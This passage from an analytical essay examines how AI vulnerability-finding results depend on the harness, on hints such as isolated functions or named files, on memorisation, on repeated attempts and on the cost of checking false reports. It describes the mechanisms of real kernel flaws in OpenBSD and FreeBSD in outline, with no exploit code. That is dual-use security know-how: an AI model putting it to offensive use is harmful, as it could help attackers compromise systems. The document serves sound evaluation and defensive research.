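| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Opus 4.7 gained 28 points from a change of harness. This figure excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting them as wrong answers cuts the gain to 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools, including a web browser in place of web search, so the gain combines the effects of the tools and the harness's design.

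The two planning harnesses had the same tools, which makes them a cleaner comparison. Haiku did 26 points better with the rater, while Gemini did 11 points better with the plan-then-execute design. Both differences are statistically significant, so which harness is better depends on the model. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. This held for the three Claude models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus's score changed more between harnesses than any other model's.

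Starace does not calculate shares, but they can be calculated from the scores in the table. The model accounts for about 75% of the variation, the harness for 13%, and the interaction between them (with some noise) for another 13%. The harness share is small even though Opus's score varied by 28 points across harnesses. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points, which lowers the average, and the gap between Haiku and the other models accounts for most of the total variation.

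Without Haiku, the model accounts for 24% of the variation among the other four models, the harness for 54% and the interaction for 22%. The model's share was high with Haiku included because Haiku is much weaker than the others.

The interaction can depend just as heavily on one model. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao and colleagues ran ten models in seven harnesses on office and software tasks. Based on their scores, the interaction accounts for 38% of the variation. One small model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored between 58 and 65 in five harnesses but 26 and 34 in the other two. Without that model, the interaction's share falls to 17%.

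Bulut's figures for Terminal-Bench also allow for large swings. The variances are 2.40 for the model, 0.22 for the harness and 0.10 for the pair. If someone moves a model between two harnesses chosen at random, the typical change in log-odds is

√(2 × (0.22 + 0.10)) = 0.8

A gain of that size raises an agent's chance of solving a task from 50% to 69%. It would therefore be ordinary for a change of harness to shift the success rate on such a task by almost 20 percentage points, even though the model's share is 88%. The equivalent difference between two random models in the same harness is about 2.2, which would raise the chance from 50% to 90%.

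*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found an even sharper contrast in tests of model safety. The harness had a tiny effect on average, but changed the result by 47.5 points for one combination of model and benchmark. The average share is therefore a poor guide to choosing a harness for a particular model.

### Ranking models or ranking agents

A leaderboard can be very good at ranking agents, meaning fixed pairs of model and harness, but poor at ranking the models inside them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) measured this on nine benchmarks. Its reliability score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in measured results that reflects lasting differences. The score ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for agents and from 0.15 to 0.84 for models.

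Their formula for models, with simpler symbols, shows why:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + P/h + R/(t × h))

When each model's score is averaged over t tasks and h harnesses, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between models is M / (M + T/t + P/h + R/(t × h)). M is the variance between models, T is the variance from particular tasks suiting particular models, P is the variance from particular harnesses suiting particular models, and R is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and R/(t × h) but doesn't change P/h. If P is as large as M, the share can't exceed 1 / (1 + ½) = 0.67 with two harnesses, however many tasks the benchmark has. Ten harnesses would raise the limit to 0.91.

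Across the nine benchmarks, adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. On the web-browsing benchmark with the lowest score, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Likewise, a vulnerability-finding benchmark that grows from 100 flaws to 1,000 but still uses one harness will rank agents more precisely, but it won't show whether its ranking of models holds in other harnesses.

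Hardy and colleagues also estimated how much models and harnesses vary across all nine benchmarks, and got standard deviations in log-odds of 0.78 for models and 0.79 for harnesses. The 95% interval for harnesses runs from 0.06 to 1.74, which includes Bulut's Terminal-Bench figure of about 0.47, even though the two sets of results look very different. There were only 13 harnesses, and 11 of them ran on one benchmark each.

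### What a vulnerability-finding grid would need

These leaderboard estimates and the GAIA shares all come from coding and general-assistant tasks. They also depend on which models and harnesses the researchers included, so 88% is not a reliable estimate of the model's share of a vulnerability discovery. *CyberGym-E2E* ran only one model in two harnesses, which is too few to estimate an interaction between model and harness.

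A different team came closer. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, gave agents the source code of real C and C++ programs and asked for an input that would make the program take a particular path deep in its code. This is one step in finding a vulnerability, and the agents could check how close each input came. Five models ran in both Claude Code and Terminus 2, a general-purpose harness:

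| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% |

In this small grid, the harness accounts for about 78% of the variation, the model for 17% and the interaction for 5%. That is nearly the opposite of Bulut's result. The five models are fairly close in ability, and Terminus 2 did very badly with most of them, so a wider range of models or a better second harness could change the shares greatly. Each agent had only one attempt per task, and the percentages exclude attempts that produced no valid score.

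A good grid for vulnerability finding would include weak and strong models from several companies, and harnesses ranging from a minimal loop to a specialised security system. The sample should match the question, so someone deciding between this year's best models should leave out much weaker ones, which would inflate the model's share. Every agent would search the same code with the same budget and no hints about where the flaws are, and the flaws would be too recent for any model to have memorised.

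The flaws should come from many projects and include different kinds of bug, because the best harness can change with the task. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 pairings of models and harnesses and found that the best harness for a model depended on the type of task, though it ran each pairing only once. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared two harnesses with Claude Opus 4.8 and found that one did better on one kind of coding work and the other did better on a second kind.

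The grid would also need a grader that checks whether the flaw is real, and harnesses that leave the important decisions to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-collection benchmark that lacked both. Its harness automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, and its grader checked mainly the format. Two leading models scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers gave those decisions to the models and checked the submitted data, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. Changing only the harness or only the grader was not enough to separate the models. A vulnerability harness that picks the files, runs a fuzzer and reports the crashes could hide differences between models in the same way.

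Testing five models in four harnesses on 100 flaws, with three runs of each combination to allow for chance, would take 6,000 attempts. With a limit of $10 per attempt, the grid would cost up to $60,000, about three times as much as Anthropic's search of OpenBSD.

Bulut suggests a leaderboard design that requires fewer pairings, in which every new model runs in one reference harness and a few strong models run in every new harness. The smallest version, with a single reference model, would need only 8 of the 20 pairings. Those 8 are just enough to estimate the separate effects of models and harnesses, but not their interaction. Estimating the interaction would require running at least some of the other 12, preferably those that combine the weakest models with the most elaborate harnesses, where a large interaction seems most likely.

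## What the system was told before it searched

Much of the work of finding a vulnerability is deciding where to look and what to suspect, so a tester who gives a model a single function, or names the kind of flaw to expect, has already done part of the search. The harness can provide the same help, for example by splitting a program into functions and giving each one to a separate agent. A tester can also provide it from hindsight, knowing where the bug is because someone else has published it. The model's input is the same either way, but a test that relies on hindsight doesn't show that the system could have reached that function by itself.

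### AISLE's isolated functions

In his April 2026 reply to Anthropic, Fort showed eight small or cheap models the FreeBSD function that contains CVE-2026-4747. Each model got a single request and no tools. He told them in the prompt that the function handles credentials from the network and that the length of one field comes from the incoming packet. All eight models reported the overflow, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

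This is good evidence that recognising this particular bug does not take an expensive model. But the flaw is a missing check on that length, so the prompt had already pointed to the relevant variable. The choice of function had also ruled out the rest of a kernel with roughly 35,000 source files.

Fort gave away more in his follow-up question, telling the models that the compiler's stack protection does not cover arrays of this type and that the kernel does not randomise its memory addresses. He then credited every model with recognising both points. Mythos Preview had learned about the missing protection only by trying to exploit the bug. Fort also asked how to fit an attack of more than 1,000 bytes into the 304 available, this time without suggesting an answer. None of the models proposed splitting the attack across several requests, as Mythos Preview had done. Several proposed other plausible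 solutions, which Fort did not test.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is much harder to see. When two computers exchange data over TCP, the receiver can report which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The bug has three parts:

- The code never checks the start of a reported range against the lower limit of the data in transit.
- The macros that compare positions in the data, SEQ_LT and SEQ_GT, give wrong answers when two positions are about 2³¹ apart, because the difference wraps around from positive to negative.
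- A range that takes advantage of both faults can empty the list and then make the kernel write through a null pointer, which crashes the machine.

Fort's prompt told the models to consider how these two macros behave when the numbers wrap around, which is most of the second part. Even so, only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full chain. Kimi K2 recovered much of it and got an A−, and the other six models got grades from B+ to F. Qwen3 32B had given the FreeBSD flaw a near-maximum severity score but described the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort acknowledges that his hints make these results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

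### The same function after the fix

After Fort published these results, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the corrected FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran both versions through seven models:

| Model | Vulnerable version: flagged | Fixed version: correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
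| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

The models flagged the vulnerable version in all 20 runs and the fixed version in 13 of 19. The most common argument for flagging the fixed version was that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length. This is wrong, because the code stores the length as an unsigned integer, which cannot be negative.

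A report is useful only to the extent that it is likelier when the code is vulnerable than when it is sound. For these runs taken together, the ratio is

P(report | vulnerable) / P(report | fixed) = (20/20) / (13/19) ≈ 1.46

Suppose, for illustration, that one function in a hundred has a flaw like this. A report would raise the chance that a given function is flawed from 1% to about 1.5%. For GPT-OSS-20b the ratio is exactly 1, so its report would leave the chance at 1%. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, and it had just three runs on each version. The fixed function is a hard test because it looks almost the same as the vulnerable one, and ordinary sound code might attract fewer false reports. But the result of eight out of eight is partly due to the models' tendency to report a flaw in whatever code they receive, and Fort grants that his prompt probably encouraged this.

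### Whole file against single function

Semgrep ran a counter-test ten days after Anthropic's announcement. It gave five models either the whole file containing the bug or only the function, with a plain request to find the vulnerability, and ran each combination eight times. The table counts the runs in which a model's main finding was in the right function. The numbers in brackets count additional runs that mentioned the function but put a different bug first. For the OpenBSD function, a run counts if it found at least one of the bug's three parts.

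| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 (7) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 (2) | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4 | 0 (1) | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 0 (1) | 7 | 1 (7) | 8 |
| All runs (of 40) | 2 (8) | 35 | 1 (10) | 32 |

Narrowing the scope greatly improved results with the same models and the same request. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD bug in all eight runs when given the whole file, but found at least two of the bug's three parts in every run when given only the function.

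People often summarise this experiment by saying that the models mostly failed even when they had the right function. The grades support that only if success means a complete explanation. On the OpenBSD function, they were:

| Model | All three parts | Two parts | One part | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
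| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

(These counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run results, which differ slightly from its totals. One of DeepSeek's two complete answers ended by concluding that the code was safe.)

The models noticed the missing lower limit in 32 of 40 runs and the null pointer in 29, but the wraparound in only 4. Fort's prompt had included the wraparound. The two experiments used mostly different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much that hint helped, but it does suggest that the hint covered the hardest step.

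No run on the FreeBSD function earned the top grade, which required giving the 400-byte limit on the field or the resulting 304-byte overflow. Another part of the code sets that limit, so a model that saw only this function could hardly have worked it out. In 25 of the 40 runs, the model named the function and gave an explanation based on how the code rounds lengths up. Rounding is a side issue because the function doesn't limit the length at all, so the grade alone doesn't show how many of those runs understood the overflow. Another ten runs named the function without giving a mechanism, which means little when the model was shown only one function. Of the remaining five, one reported a different bug and four returned nothing. Given only this function, DeepSeek named the right bug location four times. The five misses and three empty replies that Semgrep's summary lists for DeepSeek on this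 function are from runs on the whole file.

### Help that a harness can supply

Fort answers the objection about hints by saying that a well-designed harness narrows the search to such a function anyway, and that both AISLE's and Anthropic's systems do this.

The replication by Vidoc Security supports him to some extent. Vidoc gave its agents the right file, but the model under test decided how to divide it into chunks, and a separate agent then examined each chunk. The FreeBSD file became 42 chunks, and the vulnerable function was number 30. With this harness, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD bug in three runs out of three, compared with none out of eight in Semgrep's whole-file test. If the two set-ups were equally good, three successes in these 11 runs would all fall in Vidoc's only once in 165 times. The prompts, tools and graders also differed, so chunking may not explain the whole difference.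 GPT-5.4 never found the bug with the same kind of help, and neither model fully reproduced the flaws Anthropic reported in FFmpeg or in the encryption library wolfSSL.

A week after his first post, Fort published *System Over Model*, which presented nano-analyzer, a harness that doesn't need hand-picked functions. For every file in a codebase, a cheap model writes a short security briefing, uses it to search for bugs, and then reviews each finding several times. Given the 1,653-line FreeBSD file, six models detected CVE-2026-4747 in 13 of 18 runs and correctly ignored the fixed version in 17 of 18. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly flagged the fixed function every time in the earlier test, but didn't flag it in any of three runs inside nano-analyzer. The extra stages therefore seem to have fixed its worst weakness, although it detected the bug in only two of three runs, down from three of three.

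Fort then ran the harness on the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and people examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. They found several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity was still under investigation. This was a real search that started from the whole repository, but Fort does not report where CVE-2026-4747 would have ranked among the findings. He also scanned the OpenBSD kernel but does not say that the scan found the 27-year-old bug.

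An outside test shows why the ranking matters. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blog clearbluejar ran nano-analyzer on the roughly 50 files of FreeBSD's remote-procedure-call code, using two openly downloadable models. Neither run reported the bug CVE-2026-4747. Gemma 4 31B dismissed it, citing a length check that the code does not contain. GPT-OSS-20b found the bug, but its reviews disagreed and the harness discarded the finding.

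Both misses were partly bad luck. In reruns on the one file, Gemma caught the overflow 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding passed review in 11 of 14 attempts. False reports were a more lasting problem. Only one of the 30 findings from Gemma's run was a real defect, and it was a different bug. Adding a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the flaw cut the 30 findings to 5. That stage also kept CVE-2026-4747 in all five trials, but that finding had to be supplied separately because the original run had missed it.

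### IronCurtain

Niels Provos, a security researcher, makes the same argument as Fort, using a more elaborate harness. His open-source framework IronCurtain moves specialised agents through fixed stages, such as analysing the code, forming a hypothesis and testing it. Each agent starts with a fresh context and reads a shared journal of the investigation.

Provos's first test in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* was the OpenBSD bug. An agent running Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code but did not produce a working demonstration. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 through building a fuzzer for just the affected function, and then a test that crashed a virtual machine. He had a great deal of hindsight, because Anthropic had already published the bug and he had written the faulty code himself in 1998. In August, Provos reported in *The day after the zero-days* (2026) that he had reproduced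 the result with Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. He gives neither the starting prompt nor the number of attempts, so it is unclear how close to the answer these runs started.

IronCurtain's new discoveries are better evidence. With GLM 5.1 in place of Anthropic's models and the workflow unchanged, it found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library, without steering during the discovery itself. Because the flaw was unknown, nobody could have hinted at its mechanism. *Watching GLM 5.2 Escape QEMU* (Provos, June 2026) describes the same workflow finding memory errors in QEMU, a program that emulates computers, with GLM 5.2 in every role. AISLE has also reported new critical vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, including one about two decades old that lets an attacker run code remotely. These finds establish that harnesses with widely available models can discover serious bugs, but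 not that such systems would have found the bugs that Mythos Preview found, since each system may have reported whichever flaws were easiest for it.

### When the file is the only hint

*Will It Mythos?*, a benchmark of nine recent bugs that Mythos found, tests this more directly. The models get the vulnerable file and may read the rest of the repository, but they aren't told what to look for. In single runs, the best models found 4 of the 9. Several models could identify every one of these bugs when the prompt pointed to it and described it, so the remaining difficulty was mostly in the search. *I've done some things* argues that naming the file is not a hint, because auditors routinely go through a project file by file. This is right about the model's task if the harness visits every file and someone sorts out the false reports from all of them, which the benchmark does not include.

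In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) found that giving models the file helped even less. They gave three models the files for six bugs linked to Mythos, along with tools for reading the source, and ran each model three times per bug. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, Opus 4.7 in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. The models usually settled early on a different plausible flaw in the same file. Vidoc's harness restricts each agent to one chunk, which leaves fewer other flaws to settle on, and that may partly explain why an older Opus did so much better there.

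A larger study had more success with smaller models. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) collected 95 CVEs that AISLE's own system had found and gave ten inexpensive models one to seven files for each CVE. The best model found 65 of the 95 over four passes. All the authors worked for or with AISLE, but they acknowledge that naming the files is a large hint and that their results do not measure a search of the whole repository.

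The value of the hint depended heavily on the programming language. The median model found 81% of the bugs in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C. Simecek and colleagues suggest that a JavaScript or PHP file often contains everything needed to see the flaw, while a bug in C may depend on values built up across many functions elsewhere. Naming the file therefore gives away most of the answer in JavaScript or PHP, but much less in C.

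### A ladder of disclosure

These experiments start from different points, which form a rough ladder:

| What the system gets | What a success supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The repository | It can choose where to look and recognise the flaw | Whether the useful findings stand out from the false ones |
| The file | It can pick the flaw out of the surrounding code | Choosing the file |
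| The function | It can recognise the flaw when looking straight at it | Finding the place, and clearing sound code |
| The class of bug | It can confirm a suspicion of that kind | Forming the suspicion |
| The mechanism | It can follow and check an explanation | Discovery |

The first three rungs concern where the bug is and the last two concern what it is, so a test can combine rungs from both groups. For example, Anthropic's informed condition supplied the source code and the broken rule but not the bug's location. Fort's OpenBSD test supplied the function and part of the mechanism.

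A success supports a claim only about the rung where the system started and easier ones, while a failure is evidence about that rung and harder ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD bug eight times when given the function that contains it, so it would be unlikely to find the bug starting from the whole kernel with the same simple prompt. This inference fails when the evidence for a bug lies outside the function, because isolating the code then makes the task harder.

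The size of a location hint can be measured in bits, each of which halves the number of possible locations. If each of FreeBSD's 35,000 kernel files is equally likely to hold the bug, naming the right one supplies log₂ 35,000 ≈ 15.1 bits. Picking the right one of Vidoc's 42 chunks supplies another log₂ 42 ≈ 5.4 bits. A harness that ranks the files and places the right one in the top 1% supplies log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 of the first 15.1 bits by itself.

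Bits measure the size of the search, not its difficulty for a model. In Semgrep's test, the last few bits took the models from almost complete failure to partial success. But a harness can easily provide this kind of help by trying every file and function in turn, though this costs money and produces false reports. It can also go through a list of bug classes, as Cloudflare's harness does. It can't supply the bug's mechanism as easily, because describing the mechanism usually requires having understood the bug. A playbook could fairly include a standing instruction to look for wraparound in all C code, but not a prompt that names the two macros involved in a known bug, unless the harness had picked them out without being given the answer.

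That suggests testing any hint in a replication by asking whether the harness would have produced it before anyone knew about the bug, and whether it would have given similar hints for all the other code. Hindsight can also affect the choice of example. To show that nano-analyzer worked beyond FreeBSD, Fort chose the OpenSSL flaw that it detected most reliably out of 15, and said it would probably miss most of the others.

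Some studies have kept the model and harness fixed and varied how much the system was told. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, GPT-4.1 in OpenHands solved 3.45% of CyberGym's tasks with the least information, and 9.36%, 13.07% and 17.12% at the next three levels. This fivefold difference is larger than most gaps between competing models.

Which hint helps most depends on the task. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), GPT-5.5 succeeded in 19% of single attempts to break into websites, and in 36% when given the vulnerable address. Across all the agents, the best-of-three success rate rose by 12 percentage points with the address and by 3 more with the next hint. For attacks that continue inside a network after the break-in, a map of the network added nothing on average, while hints about the specific vulnerabilities added 13 points.

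Hints can also overlap. *CyberBinGym* (2026) gave agents two versions of a program, from before and after a security fix, and asked them to work out the vulnerability. Codex succeeded on 45 of 50 tasks without a description of the flaw and on 43 with one. The fix already revealed nearly everything the description could add.

### Answers the model already knows

A model that remembers the published advisory for a bug starts with the mechanism, even if the tester gave it only the repository.

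Some of the April results can't be explained by memorisation. OpenAI released the GPT-OSS models in August 2025, months before the FreeBSD bug became public, so they must have recognised it from the code. Later replications used newer models, for which memorisation can't be ruled out. Simecek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule it out either, because all 95 of their CVEs are public. *Will It Mythos?* reduces that risk by using recent bugs, but its agents had internet access and could have looked them up. Its author removed the project's version history and saw no sign that any agent had searched for the answers.

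Exposure to an example does not always help. Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short Java program from a public benchmark, which he thinks is almost certainly in large models' training data. The program appears to pass a user's input to a database but actually discards it. Most of the models from Anthropic and OpenAI still called it vulnerable.

Testing the fixed version as well is a partial check for memorisation. A model that only recognises the file and repeats the advisory will report the bug in both versions. But a model that has memorised the fix could tell the versions apart from the missing lines, so passing this check does not prove that it reasoned from the code.

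When a system finds a previously unknown flaw, the model cannot have recalled it from training, and nobody can have used knowledge of it to guide the search. But because nobody knows how many other flaws the same code contains, such finds cannot show what share of them a system would find.

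## Counting attempts, money and false alarms

A company can truthfully announce that its model found a flaw whether the model finds it on every attempt or once in a hundred. The usual way to express the difference is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. But a tester doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from n runs, of which c succeeded. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased way to do this:

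pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

In Semgrep's whole-file test, Qwen3.6-plus put the OpenBSD flaw first in one run out of eight. With n = 8 and c = 1:

- pass@1 = 1 − 7/8 = 12.5%
- pass@4 = 1 − 35/70 = 50%
- pass@8 = 1 − 0/1 = 100%

The last figure is uninformative, because when k equals n the formula gives 100% whether one run succeeded or all eight did. The 50% is uncertain too. One success in eight runs is compatible with a chance per attempt of anywhere from 0.3% to 53% (a 95% interval), so the true pass@4 could be anywhere from 1% to 95%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the formula needs independent runs and an n that is reasonably large relative to k.

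Putting 1/8 into 1 − (1 − p)⁴ gives 41%, but estimates made this way are too low on average, because overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k). GPT-5.4 put the FreeBSD flaw first in two of Semgrep's eight whole-file runs, so its chance of at least one success in two attempts is about 46%, and its chance of two successes is about 4%. The first number matters to an attacker, who needs to succeed only once, and the second matters to a company that relies on an automatic review to catch the same mistake every time.

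### The true report among the false ones

Pass@k doesn't count false reports, which outnumbered correct ones in an early experiment. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Sean Heelan (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on a flaw he had already found by hand in ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code, told it to look for places where the program uses memory it has already released, and ran the same request 100 times. The model reported the flaw in 8 runs, found no bug in 66 and reported something false in 28. (The counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.5 in none.

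These results give o3 a pass@10 of 58% and Sonnet 3.7 a pass@10 of 27%. But Heelan could pick out o3's eight correct reports because he already knew the bug. Someone who didn't know it would have had 36 reports to check, 28 of them wrong.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for this situation. Suppose someone makes N runs and picks one of the resulting reports at random. The chance that it is correct is

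S = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

where a is the chance that a run produces a true report and s is the chance that it produces any report. With Heelan's figures, a is 0.08 and s is 0.36, so ten runs give S = 22%, far below the pass@10 of 58%. A thousand runs would still give 22%, because S can never exceed a / s, the share of reports that are true. Meanwhile pass@k would climb towards 100%. As *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out, more attempts cannot separate true answers from false ones when the checker lets some false ones through.

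A good oracle removes this ceiling. Carlini and colleagues made several hundred runs on FFmpeg for roughly $10,000 and had found no false positives, because AddressSanitizer confirmed each crash. Pass@k is a fair measure for such bugs. Model judges are much less reliable. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges, although judges of code may do better or worse.

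People can also get past the ceiling by reading every report, which is how Heelan made his discovery. He gave o3 all of the server's command handlers at once, about 12,000 lines, and it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. Among the other reports, he noticed a flaw he hadn't known about, now CVE-2025-37899. He estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

Heelan also realised from the new report that his own fix for the first flaw was inadequate. Some of o3's earlier reports had already described the problem, but he was not sure he would have read them all closely enough to notice. Pass@k would count such a report as a success even if nobody read it.

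### Why the tenth attempt adds less than the first

Extra attempts also help less than an average success rate suggests. In Iyengar's example from mathematics, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per attempt. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Testers can avoid overestimating the benefit of extra attempts by calculating pass@k for each flaw and then averaging the results.

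Adding a second model helps only if it succeeds where the first one fails. In Iyengar's data, another small model, Gemma-7B, struggled with mostly the same problems (the correlation was 0.80). Qwen3.6-plus and Opus 4.6 were a more useful pair in Semgrep's whole-file test. Qwen always mentioned the right OpenBSD function and Opus never did, while the results on FreeBSD were nearly the reverse. One run of each model would probably have mentioned both functions, which eight runs of Opus did not.

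In a search for unknown flaws, later runs also find fewer new ones because they rediscover what earlier runs found. Anthropic reduced this problem by giving each agent a different file. *A prompt that finds deep logic bugs* (2026), by the login software company WorkOS, describes giving each scan a record of what previous scans of the same area examined and reported.

Passing notes between runs is sensible, but the runs are then no longer independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the pass@k formula is valid only if earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. A team that passes notes should report how many distinct flaws the whole series found and what the series cost, instead of pass@k.

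### The cost of a confirmed vulnerability

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, divide the cost of a search, including the cost of checking its reports, by the number of reports that turn out to be real. With one more term for duplicates, the formula is

cost per new vulnerability = (R + N × h × w) / (N × t × d)

- R is the cost of all the runs, including those that found nothing.
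- N is the number of reports.
- h is the hours a person needs to check one report, and w is that person's hourly cost.
- t is the share of reports that are real.
- d is the share of real reports that are new, after removing duplicates and flaws that somebody already knew about.

Suppose a large model and a small one search the same code, and the small one is ten times cheaper to run. Checking a report takes an hour and costs $100. The numbers are invented:

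| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of all runs | $5,000 | $500 |
| Reports | 50 | 200 |
| Real | 40 | 30 |
| Real and new | 20 | 20 |
| **Run cost per new vulnerability** | **$250** | **$25** |
| Cost of checking | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total cost per new vulnerability** | **$500** | **$1,025** |

The small model is much cheaper to run, but its total cost is twice as high once people have checked its reports. The two models break even when a check costs $30, or 18 minutes of the reviewer's time. If an oracle can bring the cost of a check below that, the small model is cheaper overall.

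The share of reports that turn out to be real varies widely. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after the share of submissions they could confirm as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. They were reading more than 20 reports for each real one. By April the share had recovered to around 16%, or about six reports for each real one.

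Reports that have gone through better filters need much less checking. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, reviewers assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real. Only 62.4% were as severe as that rating implied, so a confirmed severe vulnerability costs about 45% more than a confirmed vulnerability of any severity.

A real finding can also lose its novelty while it waits for review. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 entries in Anthropic's public ledger that the developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claimed accuracy because the ledger listed 245 findings as withdrawn and 202 as fixed. But a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily false, and most of the 2,736 entries were still unresolved, so these numbers don't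 give a false-positive rate.

The time needed to check a report depends heavily on the evidence it includes. In a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, Liu, Lyu and colleagues found that the odds of a report being valid were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped reproduce the bug. Using AI to write the report made no such difference. But maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.1% of others, so somebody still has to run them. WorkOS likewise found that scans were cheap compared with careful review. Its scans since March 2026, more than a thousand in total, have produced dozens of worthwhile findings.

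### Many cheap runs against one expensive run

LiveOverflow, a researcher writing for the security company Hacktron, argues that a small model run repeatedly can beat a large model run once. In his example, the large model finds a flaw 90% of the time, and the small one finds it 50% of the time at a tenth of the cost. If the runs are independent, four runs of the small model have a 94% chance of finding the flaw at 40% of the cost.

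Hacktron tested this idea on oauth2-proxy, a program that checks logins on behalf of other web applications. Its researchers had found two ways to bypass the login check, using Claude Code and human guidance. Hacktron then ran its own automated pipeline with eight models and counted how often each one found the two flaws. The last two columns below are calculated from its results, and the final one assumes that a person checks every candidate finding at $25 each (15 minutes at $100 an hour):

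| Model | Flaw A | Flaw B | Candidates per run | Cost per run | Run cost per known flaw found | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 260 | $79 | $46 | $3,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1,120 | $122 | $105 | $24,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 180 | $7.30 | $24 | $15,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 30 | $12 | $11 | $690 |
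| GPT-5.4 mini | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 490 | $10 | $8 | $9,400 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 78 | $2.80 | $7 | $4,900 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 390 | $55 | $37 | $6,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 264 | $3.70 | $2 | $3,500 |

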